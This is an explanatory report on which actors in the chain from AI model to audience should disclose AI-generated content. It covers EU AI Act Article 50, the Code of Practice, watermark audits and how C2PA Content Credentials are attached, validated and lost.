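# Who should disclose AI involvement in content: developers, deployers, publishers or platforms

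## The actors between an AI model and its audience

Disclosure of AI involvement means telling people, or the software they use, that an AI system made or altered a picture, a recording, a video or a text. It can take the form of a label, which people can see or hear, such as the words "made with AI" under an image, or a mark, which is a signal in the file or attached to it that software can read. Some companies adopted one or both voluntarily as image generators became good enough to fool people, and lawmakers have since made some disclosure compulsory. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret that article, list deception, impersonation and fraud among the risks that disclosure should reduce. By March 2026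 California, India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into force, according to Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception.

A disclosure rule has to say who must disclose. This is hard because the person who knows that AI made a picture is often not the one who shows it to the audience. Someone may generate an image with AI weeks before it appears in a newspaper or feed in another country, and an ordinary image file won't carry that information unless someone makes sure it does.

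Waugh (2026) reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that a psychology expert used as a source by several outlets was an AI creation. Whoever invented the therapist knew this, but readers of Vice and Forbes had to rely on the outlets to tell them. A month later, in the opinion column *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’*, Slager (2026) accused the news site Axios of using a fake AI image as evidence when it debunked a claim about a candidate and an upturned American flag.

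### Who the actors are

The names below refer to roles, and one company can hold several. Google, for example, trains image models, offers them to the public in its Gemini app and owns YouTube, where some of their output appears.

The first actor is the model developer, the company that trains the AI model. It knows how the model works and can change how it generates content. Diffusion models, for instance, start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and a developer can plant a fixed pattern in that noise which special software can later find in the finished image. The developer rarely knows what anybody does with the picture. If other firms reach the model through an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers), the developer handles every request, but if it publishes the model for download, it sees nothing after that. Few companies hold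 this position. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. Where a tool named the outside model it ran on, that model nearly always came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs.

Most people use AI models through an app, a website or a chatbot, and the company behind that product is the provider. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider knows that its tool produced the image, has the user's prompt, and handles the file when the user saves it. It can therefore easily add a mark, or lose one that the developer supplies. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that such losses were common. Of ten systems they tried on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run models, only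 two produced images with a mark they could detect, although the developers of the underlying models often mark images from their own products. They may have missed non-standard marks, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Examples include an advertising agency, a ministry, or a newsroom that generates its own illustrations. The deployer normally knows more than anyone else in the chain, because it knows both that AI made the picture and whether the scene in it took place. A private person who makes a fake for fun knows just as much but is not a deployer under the Act. The deployer also chooses the words that first go out with the picture, but it may lack technical understanding. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which describes the wider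 AI supply chain, similarly observes that users in general understand best what they will do with the AI, but may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the chain.

A publisher issues content to the public and is responsible for it. If its own staff generated a picture, it is also a deployer and knows everything a deployer knows. If the picture came from outside, the publisher knows who supplied it and what the supplier said about it, which may be nothing. It can investigate by questioning the supplier, running detection software or sending a reporter to check. It also controls the caption, and readers trust the picture partly because they trust the publisher.

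The uploader is whoever posts a file on a platform. This may be the deployer, the publisher or a stranger who copied the picture and doesn't know how it was made. Platforms still rely on uploaders to disclose AI use, typically through a toggle or a field in the upload form, as Sekwenz (2026) points out in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, counted 14 platforms with rules on when users disclose AI involvement. According to *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), identical AI content can draw markedly different engagement depending on whether the creator admits the AI use, the platform detects it or the creator hides it, so an uploader may have a financial reason not to disclose. Some uploaders also set out to deceive, and a toggle will not make them disclose. Summers (2026), in *Australian news sensationalised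 with clickbait AI images*, described a Facebook page, run from Sri Lanka, that posed as an Australian news site and posted AI images as photographs of breaking news.

The platform hosts and distributes what others post. It knows the account, the upload time and whatever marks its software can still read in the file, but it does not see how the content was made. It controls the upload form, the processing of the file (which can remove marks) and how the post is displayed. Many platforms do not rely only on uploaders to disclose AI use, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found 13 that describe their own techniques for detecting AI content.

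The audience comes last and usually knows least. Readers can look for a label, weigh the source and, if they care enough, run a detection tool. Some, such as fact-checkers, do this professionally. Platforms also ask ordinary readers to report suspected AI content. Sekwenz doubts that readers can do much of this work, because they may fail to recognise such content and some will make accusations for tactical reasons.

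### Marks and labels

A mark can be stored in a file's metadata, the descriptive fields saved alongside the picture, or it can be a watermark, which software embeds in the pixels, sound or words. Metadata is easy to add but also easy to lose, for example when a website converts the file. A watermark is harder to remove. A person looking at the picture won't notice either one. The European Commission describes a machine-readable mark as one that software can recognise and extract without human intervention, and a label as something people can perceive without special tools.

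People scrolling past an image learn nothing from an invisible watermark unless the platform or someone else turns it into a visible notice. In August 2026, two images circulated on Facebook that supposedly showed a town in Nepal before and after a flash flood. Lead Stories ran both through OpenAI's Verify tool and found in each a SynthID watermark, a type of mark that Google developed and OpenAI's image tools also apply (*Fact Check*, 2026). The watermarks had survived being posted to Facebook, so a fact-checker who looked for them could confirm that AI was involved.

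Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of what they received, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some of the fault lay with developers, since Meta's generator did not seem to add one of the industry's standard kinds of metadata. But platforms sometimes miss marks that are present. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and concluded that those three platforms were not checking the metadata field that held the mark.

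Labels have a different weakness, which is that a reader who cannot check a label has to trust whoever placed it. A dishonest uploader leaves the label off, and a careless one may put it on a real photograph. A mark can back up a label if people outside the company that made the mark can read it, but at present they often can't. In August 2026, Indicator looked for tools that detect the output of thirteen AI companies. It found tools for six of them and fooled all but one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) adds that the EU's rules do not require anyone independent of the vendor to audit a mark. Even when a mark backs up a label, therefore, readers have to trust the company that runs the detector.

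A mark or a label can indicate how a picture was made, but not whether the event it depicts happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes the same point about automated detection. A genuine photograph of a flood in another town, published under a false caption, would pass every test for AI.

### The flooded town hall

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A photorealistic image shows a town hall flooded up to its ground-floor windows. The town and the building are real, but the flood never happened. Company A trained the model that produced the image, and company B built an image tool on that model. A freelancer used B's tool to illustrate charity C's appeal for flood defences. Newspaper D reprinted the image from the appeal beside an article on extreme weather, then posted the article on platform E, where a reader saw it. In this version, nobody means to deceive anyone.

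Company A can put a watermark in everything its model produces. If Company B sends its requests to A's servers, A has records that it generated the image but doesn't know the image is for a charity. If B runs a downloaded copy of the model, A doesn't know the image exists. B knows that AI made the image and has the prompt, which may well contain the words "flooded town hall". B can also write a mark into the file, but it can't tell whether the freelancer will keep the image private or a newspaper will publish it.

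The freelancer knows the facts that matter, which are that this is an AI image and that there was no flood. But the freelancer can only tell the charity, not readers, or write a note that the charity might not pass on. Charity C knows what the freelancer told it, can ask for more, and writes the caption. If C's designer crops the picture and exports it in a new format, this may accidentally remove any metadata that B added.

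Newspaper D finds the image on a charity's website, perhaps with the caption "What the next storm could do", which D's editor cuts for space. The editor could check the picture by ringing the charity or the town hall, or by uploading it to a detection tool, but might only do so on a slow day. Platform E then receives a file from a newspaper's account. Unless E's software finds a surviving mark, the post looks like any other newspaper's post, and the reader sees a flood and the newspaper's name. Yet D and E are the only actors who can show this reader a notice at the moment of reading, D in its caption and E in its interface.

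The freelancer therefore knows the most about the AI's involvement, but D and E are the ones in contact with the reader, and the information has to pass through people who each have other things to do. Suppose that each of the four handovers (freelancer to charity, charity to newspaper, newspaper to platform, platform to reader) preserved the information 80% of the time, independently of the others. The reader would then learn of the AI in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of such cases. The 80% is made up, and real handovers are surely not independent, but the multiplication shows how a chain of fairly careful people can leave most readers uninformed. If a watermark from A or B survived all the way to E, the information would not depend on the first three handovers, but E would still have to look for the watermark and display what it found.

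Small changes to the example would change who knows what. If D's own picture desk had generated the image, the newspaper would know it was AI-generated and the problem would mostly disappear. If a stranger copied the image from D's post and uploaded it again with the words "Happening now", even a perfect caption from C or D would be lost, and only a mark within the image could still identify it as AI-generated.

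### Five tests for assigning a duty

Five tests help in deciding which of these actors should have to disclose.

- *Knowledge*: a duty fits an actor who knows, or can readily find out, that AI made or altered the content.
- *Control*: the actor must be able to add the mark or label, or to keep it in place.
- *Contact with the audience*: a notice works best from an actor whose words or interface people have in front of them when they see the content.
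- *Cost*: the money, effort and lost custom that the duty imposes should be bearable for the actor, and lower than they would be for others who could achieve the same result.
- *Ease of enforcement*: an authority should be able to find the actor, notice a breach and penalise it.

The tests can point to more than one actor, since one company can add a mark and another can display a label. The AI Act takes roughly this approach, requiring providers to mark content and deployers to label it.

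## Marking at the source by those who supply AI systems

Company B, which built the image tool in the town hall example, is a provider, so Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires it to mark what the tool generates. Providers must mark almost everything their systems generate, while Article 50(4) requires deployers to label only some content. People often confuse the two duties. The EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, overstated the labelling duty when it wrote that the Act has required a label on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August.

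### What a provider has to do

The duty applies to systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, whether or not the provider charges for them. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Act also reaches companies outside the EU if people use the output of their systems inside it. Without that reach, the duty would not cover most of the providers it is meant for. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked up where the providers of 40 popular image tools were registered and found only three in the EU. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), however, the final version of the European Commission's Guidelines adds that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system in the EU should not by itself trigger the duty.

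Under the Act, providers must ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format", by whatever technique they choose. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) mention watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the finished picture and stores in a database, without changing the picture. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), which compares the Act with the documents that interpret it, the Guidelines let a provider use one technique or several.

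Outputs must also be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A secret watermark that only B's engineers can read would therefore not be enough. The provider has to make a means of detection available, and ordinary people have to be able to understand the result. Until the industry settles on standard tools, B may use its own detector, someone else's or a shared one, but it remains responsible for whether that detector meets the Act.

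The marking and detection technique must have four qualities, which the Guidelines define roughly as follows.

- *Effective*: the provider's tools find the marks, and people can tell from the result that AI made or altered the content.
- *Reliable*: the technique accurately separates AI content from other content, across many kinds of material. A detector that flagged a genuine photograph of a flood would fail here.
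- *Robust*: it stays accurate under varying conditions, for instance after somebody has compressed the file or taken a screenshot.
- *Interoperable*: marks and detectors work across different companies' systems. Ideally, an editor could check a picture without first knowing which tool made it.

No single technique currently has all four qualities. Signed metadata is a record of origin with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. It comes closest to being interoperable because companies already share a standard for it, but files lose it easily. A watermark lasts better, but usually only its maker's software can detect it.

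The Act requires the four qualities only as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Orrick reports that metadata alone may suffice in narrow cases, such as a system in a controlled and closed environment. It is hard to predict how much allowance authorities will make for cost in other cases.

### Outputs that need no mark

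Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, AI that does not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Suppose the freelancer had started from a real photograph of the town hall. B would not have to mark the image if the tool had only sharpened it, reduced the noise or trimmed the edges, but would have to if the tool had added the floodwater, because the Guidelines treat inserting or removing objects as manipulation. With text, correcting grammar is standard editing, but summarising or rewriting in a way that changes style and meaning is not.

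Orrick notes that some operations could count as either editing or alteration, and that the Guidelines do not specify which. Orrick's summary lists conversion to black and white under both.

Commentators also disagree about whether AI translations need a mark. Reed Smith says the final Guidelines expressly exclude them, along with source code, short outputs, messages between machines and the intermediate stages of closed production workflows. Orrick says translations do need a mark. Reed Smith is probably right, because it compared the final version with the draft, while parts of Orrick's table are still headed "Draft Guidelines".

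These exclusions mostly concern material that would be pointless or impractical to mark. William Fry, another law firm, gives captions and interface labels as examples of short outputs. When a studio passes a video through several AI steps in a closed workflow, the early versions may go unmarked, but the final one must be marked. Real-time content in video games may also be exempt if marking it is technically infeasible and players are told in the game that AI is used.

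According to Reed Smith, the exclusion for industrial and business use applies only if all three of its conditions are met. The organisation must not intend to share the output externally, the system must run in a controlled environment, and there must be safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as limiting access by job role. A tool that the public can use never qualifies, though a factory that generates pictures of faulty parts to train its own inspectors might.

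### Model developers, open models and rebranded tools

Article 50(2) does not bind company A if A only supplies the model. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act's reference to "general-purpose AI systems" therefore does not cover A. Developers of general-purpose models have duties elsewhere in the Act, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found none aimed directly at AI-generated content. Article 50(2) does apply to a developer that also runs an app. OpenAI, for instance, must mark what ChatGPT produces because it is ChatGPT's provider.

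B may still rely on A's watermark, which would often be sensible because A can add a mark during generation, whereas B can only add one to the finished picture. But B remains responsible if the mark is missing or B's own processing destroys it. William Fry therefore advises companies in B's position to obtain warranties from their supplier and evidence that the supplier's mark is present, persistent and compliant. A small app maker may not have the bargaining power to get either from a large developer, and Rijsbosch and colleagues worry that compliance will disproportionately burden such firms.

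Open-source systems are not exempt. If B gave its tool away with the source code, it would still owe the same marks. According to Reed Smith, however, the final Guidelines distinguish between a complete open-source system and an open-source component, which can be software, data, a tool or a model. Components fall outside Article 50. A developer can therefore publish an image model for download without building in any mark, and the duty arises only when somebody turns the model into a system. If the freelancer runs the downloaded model at home with a few lines of code, no app company is involved, and it is hard to see whom an authority would usefully pursue for the missing mark.

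Companies often adapt a model before they build on it, for example by training it further on a particular visual style. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that a company is a provider if it uses another's model, adapted or not, in a product under its own name, even if it never reveals whose model it is. The Act's definition suggests the same for a company that reworks somebody else's finished tool and sells it under its own brand. A charity that uses B's tool and crops the result does not become a provider.

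It is harder to say who the provider is on Hugging Face, which puts a small interface on some model pages so that visitors can try the model in the browser. Hugging Face supplies the interface, but the model's owner controls the model and can adjust the interface's settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues think Hugging Face could be the provider in some of these cases, but they consider the question open.

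The first draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with Article 50, imposed firm obligations on model developers who signed it (Slaughter and May, 2026). The final version only encourages them to build marks into their models, which fits the Act better because Article 50 covers AI systems rather than models. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, listed the requirements for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among four areas that needed strengthening.

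Rijsbosch and colleagues had earlier proposed two legal routes to the same end. The Commission could classify the most advanced image models as posing systemic risk, which would require their developers to take extra measures, perhaps including watermarks. Or it could treat a ready-to-use API as a system, which would make A a provider whenever B sends requests to A's servers. Authorities would then have fewer firms to watch. If the model itself added the watermark, B would also have to remove it deliberately to produce unmarked images, rather than just neglect to add one.

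### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission, six independent experts wrote it, and more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments took part. One section is for providers and the other for deployers. A company can sign either section or both, but it can't pick individual commitments.

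The Code's provider section is stricter about technique than the Guidelines. For audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories must use at least two layers. One is metadata with a digital signature and a secure timestamp, and the other is an imperceptible watermark, which serves as a backup when a file loses its metadata. The Code names no product for the metadata, but the IPTC (2026) points out that only C2PA, the industry standard for signed provenance records, fits the description.

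Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, has nowhere to store metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only in texts of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The watermark slightly influences the model's choice of words, and software needs a fair amount of text to recognise the pattern. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic will watermark the text of future Claude models, without hidden characters or anything that identifies the user. Some critics argue that influencing word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, says quality suffers only in very short texts, which the threshold excludes.

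Signatories must also offer a detector, normally for free, although small providers may charge heavy users. The detector has to show whether its result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. For plain text, where detection is less reliable, providers may for now restrict access to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. Ordinary readers may therefore have no way to check whether a long text came from a chatbot. The Code does not require forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, because the drafters judged it too immature.

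Garina points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet for AI content marks or the detectors that read them. Providers will start by testing their marks and detectors with their own methods.

The Code adds no legal obligations to the Act, as the Commission maintains, but authorities are likely to measure everyone against it. On 8 and 9 July 2026 the Commission and then the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can rely on it, though adherence is not conclusive proof, and authorities may count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may have to compare their measures with the Code's and answer more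 requests for information. A provider that uses only metadata could in theory comply without signing, but it would have to explain why one layer of marking is enough when the Code's drafters concluded that it isn't.

Indicator counted 82 signatories to the provider section in August, and the European Commission's (2026) list had 103 by 18 November. The same list had 219 signatories to the deployer section and 266 organisations in all. These totals are a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers, because the provider list includes Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and many small firms alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the provider list. Black Forest Labs is on it, but Stability AI, the other main supplier of models to the tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues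 tested, is not.

A company can mark its output without signing the Code of Practice. For example, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), which describes Google's work on SynthID and other transparency tools, lists ElevenLabs among Google's partners. The EBU credits TikTok and other companies with launching detectors in recent months.

### Deadlines, fines and supervision

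Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave providers until 2 December to add marks if their systems were already on the market. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these providers now have to mark their output too. Most well-known image tools predate August, so the December deadline applied to them. Pictures generated and made available before 2 August need no mark, so a large stock of unmarked AI images will stay online without breaching Article 50.

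By 2 February 2027, the next deadline, signatories of the Code must have a way to make their detection tools interoperable. Until then, an editor checking a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000.

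National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale in their country comply with EU law, supervise the duty. The Guidelines do not bind them, though in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) Stephenson Harwood expects the Guidelines to shape enforcement across the EU. On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines, which would apply once it had formally adopted them in every language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The EU's Official Journal published them in November as C/2026/6005, three months after the duty had begun.

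### How many tools mark their output

The best numbers on marking come from an audit that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in 2025, well before the duty applied. They asked each tool for a picture of "A PhD student" and a fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a tool refused the Trump prompt, they asked for a flooded river in Maastricht instead. They then read each file's metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and searched the provider's documentation and code for mentions of marking.

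The study found marks on test images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Five of those systems marked only some of their images, and without them the share falls to 28%. The share differed greatly between companies that had trained their own model and those that had not.

| Where the system's model came from | Systems tested | Marked | Marked only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
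| Another company's model, through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| A model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| An undisclosed model under the provider's own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 |

One explanation is that the companies that train models are large and have the money and skill to mark images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that self-interest also matters. Many of the companies that mark their images also run social networks or search engines and don't want them filled with unidentified AI content. They may also want to keep AI images out of the data on which they train future models. An app maker with one product has neither reason, and its customers may prefer pictures without any sign of AI.

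Twelve of the 50 systems used metadata, but only five of those used the signed C2PA kind. Eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini was the only system in which the researchers found both, and its metadata was not C2PA. As far as they could detect, then, none of the systems had the two layers that signatories to the Code, which came a year later, now promise. OpenAI, which used only C2PA in the audit, has since added SynthID.

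Seven of the thirteen companies in Indicator's August 2026 survey with WITNESS also had no dedicated public detector, although all thirteen had at least a million monthly users by web traffic estimates. Indicator described the missing tools as an apparent breach of current law. That may be true in California, whose parallel law applied at once, but in the EU, providers of older systems still had until December to comply.

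Both studies predate the end of the grace period, so neither measures how many providers comply now, but they do show how far many were from complying. If the newspaper's editor had run the town hall picture through all six detectors that existed in August and found nothing, the picture could still have come from one of the seven companies without a detector, a downloaded model that adds no mark, or a tool whose own detector had missed it.

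## Content Credentials and how they travel with a file

The signed record expected of providers under the Code of Practice will in practice be a Content Credential, which follows the C2PA standard. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, grew out of earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its steering committee now also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony and the image authentication firm Truepic, and IPTC (2026) counts over 400 other members. Anyone may use the standard without joining. It covers ordinary photographs and news footage as well as AI output, so a credential alone doesn't mean that AI was involved.

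### What a credential contains

C2PA calls the record a manifest or, more plainly, a "Content Credential". In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest contains assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, such as which program made it or what an editor did to it. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim.

Hashes link these parts. A hash is a short number that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different hash. Suppose company B's tool supports C2PA and the freelancer asks it for a picture of a flooded town hall. Following C2PA's guidance for developers, B's software writes an assertion that it created the picture, with a code meaning that the source was a trained AI model. It writes another assertion containing the picture's hash. Then it puts a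 hash of each assertion into the claim and signs the claim with B's private key, a secret number that only B holds. B signs the picture only indirectly, but if anyone changes the picture, its hash will no longer match the one in the assertion.

A validator, C2PA's term for a program that checks credentials, can test each link. It checks the signature with B's public key, then checks that each assertion's hash matches the one in the claim and that the picture's hash matches the one in the assertion. If somebody painted out the floodwater, the picture's hash would no longer match. If somebody rewrote the assertion to name a camera as the source, the assertion's hash would no longer match. A forger could rewrite the claim as well, but would then have to sign it with a different key, and the validator would show a different signer.

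The picture's hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, and the specification lets software leave out other metadata too. A claim also separates the assertions the signer made from those it only gathered. If the freelancer's caption is among the gathered ones, B's signature shows that the caption was there when B signed, but not whether it is accurate.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a dedicated assertion for AI disclosure and a way to record which region of a picture AI changed. If the freelancer had used AI to add water to a real photograph, the manifest could mark the water as AI-made and the roof as untouched.

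When the freelancer crops the picture, its pixels change, so the hash in B's manifest no longer matches. An editor that supports C2PA adds a new manifest with the hash of the cropped picture, an assertion recording the crop, and a reference to B's version as an "ingredient". B's manifest stays in the file as history, including its statement that AI made the picture, and a validator can still check B's signature. If the freelancer pasted the town hall into a collage, the collage's manifest would list several ingredients.

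### Whose signature counts

Anyone can create a key and sign with it, so a validator also has to decide which signers to recognise. C2PA relies on certificates, as web browsers do when they check that a site belongs to a bank. A certificate authority confirms who holds a key, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. C2PA (2025) dates the official list to version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, although an interim list remained in use after that. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Content signed with a certificate from that list while the certificate was valid will still pass, but only under the older trust model.

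Certificates expire, and a picture may outlast the one used to sign it by decades. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that C2PA therefore has another list, for authorities that issue trusted timestamps. A timestamp lets a validator conclude that the signer's certificate was still valid at the time of signing.

A product that creates credentials must go through C2PA's conformance programme to get a certificate under the official list. C2PA soft-launched the programme in June 2025 and later opened it fully. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, and accepted products appear in the public Conforming Products List.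 It is less clear how much checking follows an application. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which records a presentation shortly before the launch, describes two levels of assurance and a first phase in which applicants declare for themselves that they meet the requirements.

The certificates in this system belong to products. A valid manifest on the town hall picture would identify B's tool, and one on the cropped version would identify the editing program, but neither would have to name the freelancer. A charity or newspaper that wants its own name in the record adds an identity assertion, which it signs with a separate certificate. IPTC says that certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the cost comes from building signing into a newsroom's production system. It also keeps a list of verified news publishers so that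 validators can recognise a newspaper's certificate.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that a recognised signer signed the record, and that the record and the covered parts of the file have not changed since. It does not prove that the record is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging provenance data "good" or "bad", and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A genuine photograph with a false caption would therefore also pass this check.

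Even a statement that a camera took a picture can mislead, because someone can point a camera at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* makes this harder by checking whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, the service for photographers covers only still images.

A missing credential proves even less. The town hall picture could lack one because B never attached it, somebody's software dropped it, or the freelancer deliberately removed it. A genuine photograph from an older camera would look the same to a validator. Validators only read what somebody put in the file and don't run AI detection, so a picture without a credential might be human-made or AI-made.

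### Who attaches credentials

In July 2026, IPTC listed OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft as companies that embed credentials in AI-generated content. Google's Gemini began doing so after the 2025 audit of image generators.

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first camera to sign pictures. Nikon, Canon and Sony have since released models that can do so, several of them aimed at news organisations. Phones reach far more people, and Google announced in September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones would support C2PA (Goldman, 2025, *Big Tech's C2PA Content Credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*). Google also uses C2PA records to identify AI edits in Google Photos and to tell YouTube viewers that a video was captured with a camera.

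Samsung took a narrower approach with the Galaxy S25, which attaches credentials only to pictures that the user has edited with AI. Some accounts say the phone signs every picture at capture, but IPTC's description is more specific. A credential on an S25 picture is therefore a sign of AI editing, whereas one from a signing camera is evidence that a camera took the picture. Because the same symbol appears in both cases, readers need to open the record to learn which one applies.

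Publishers have also started to sign their content. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and in October 2026 Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on some of the British government's own content. A month earlier, Fotoware, which sells software for managing picture libraries, added support for Content Credentials from capture to publication, as blooloop reported in *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). This matters because a newspaper's images usually pass through a picture library before publication.

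These announcements have had little visible effect on websites so far. Metawatch, an IPTC project, checks images from websites for manifests. On 1 July 2026 it found one in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% on 19 May, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Judging by where the manifests turned up, Metawatch seems to sample mostly news sites, in countries from Kyrgyzstan to Chad, but IPTC does not state alongside the figures how it chooses the sites. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own site, which signs the pictures on its blog, and the other 11 make up 0.16% of the sample.

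OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. Metawatch can't distinguish an image that never had a manifest from one that lost it, so the 0.22% doesn't measure how much AI imagery news sites use or how often they drop credentials. But a reader who wanted to check the record behind a picture on these sites would almost never find one. Most readers would not see a record anyway, since browsers don't display credentials unless the reader installs an extension or the website shows them.

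### How files lose their credentials

Most credentials are probably lost unintentionally. The manifest is usually stored in the file next to the picture data. When a program converts, shrinks or recompresses a picture, it writes a new file, and unless it supports C2PA, it omits the manifest. A screenshot captures only what is on the screen, so it never contains the manifest. A newspaper's publishing system may produce half a dozen sizes of each picture for different devices, and each needs its own signature. The pictures then go to a content delivery network, a set of servers that store copies close to readers and often compress them again.

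Social networks also remove manifests. Goedecke, a software engineer, reports that sending a signed picture as a Facebook message and downloading it again strips the manifest. Part of the reason may be cost, since a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes of storage, and the platform would send the extra data with every view. It could avoid much of this by storing manifests separately, which C2PA allows, and sending one only when a reader asks for it, but anyone who downloaded the picture would still get it without the record. LinkedIn already has a version of this problem, because it displays a "cr" symbol and the details of the credential but strips the manifest from the copy it shows.

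Sometimes software changes the picture but keeps the manifest. The hash then no longer matches, and a validator reports that somebody altered the image after signing, even if the only change was compression. One of Metawatch's 15 images failed in this way.

Publishers may also remove manifests on purpose. IPTC recommends that, for now, they strip every existing manifest at publication and write a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources, whose names or locations might be in the older manifests. It would also delete company B's statement that AI made the town hall, unless newspaper D noticed it and copied it into the new manifest. D's new credential could leave out the AI and still be valid.

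What a validator finds when the picture reaches platform E therefore depends on the route:

| What happened on the way | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed B's file | A valid manifest from B, recording that AI made the picture |
| The freelancer cropped it in an editor that supports C2PA | A valid manifest from the editor, with B's manifest as an ingredient |
| The charity's designer exported it from software that ignores C2PA | Nothing |
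| The newspaper's servers compressed it but kept the manifest | A manifest that no longer matches the picture |
| The newspaper stripped the old manifests and signed afresh | A valid manifest from the newspaper, which mentions AI only if the newspaper recorded it |

### Getting a lost record back

A missing manifest can be recovered through what C2PA calls a soft binding. When B generates the town hall image, it can save a copy of the manifest in an online repository and embed an identifier in the pixels as a watermark. If the charity's designer later loses the manifest, platform E's software can read the identifier and use it to retrieve the copy. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose. Unlike the hash in the manifest, it stays much the same after cropping or compression, so software can search a database for the closest match.

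All of this works only if B stored a copy. A watermark that indicates only that AI made the picture can't be used to find the picture's history, though it may be enough for many purposes. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral in July 2026, and that detection tools identified it by an invisible watermark.

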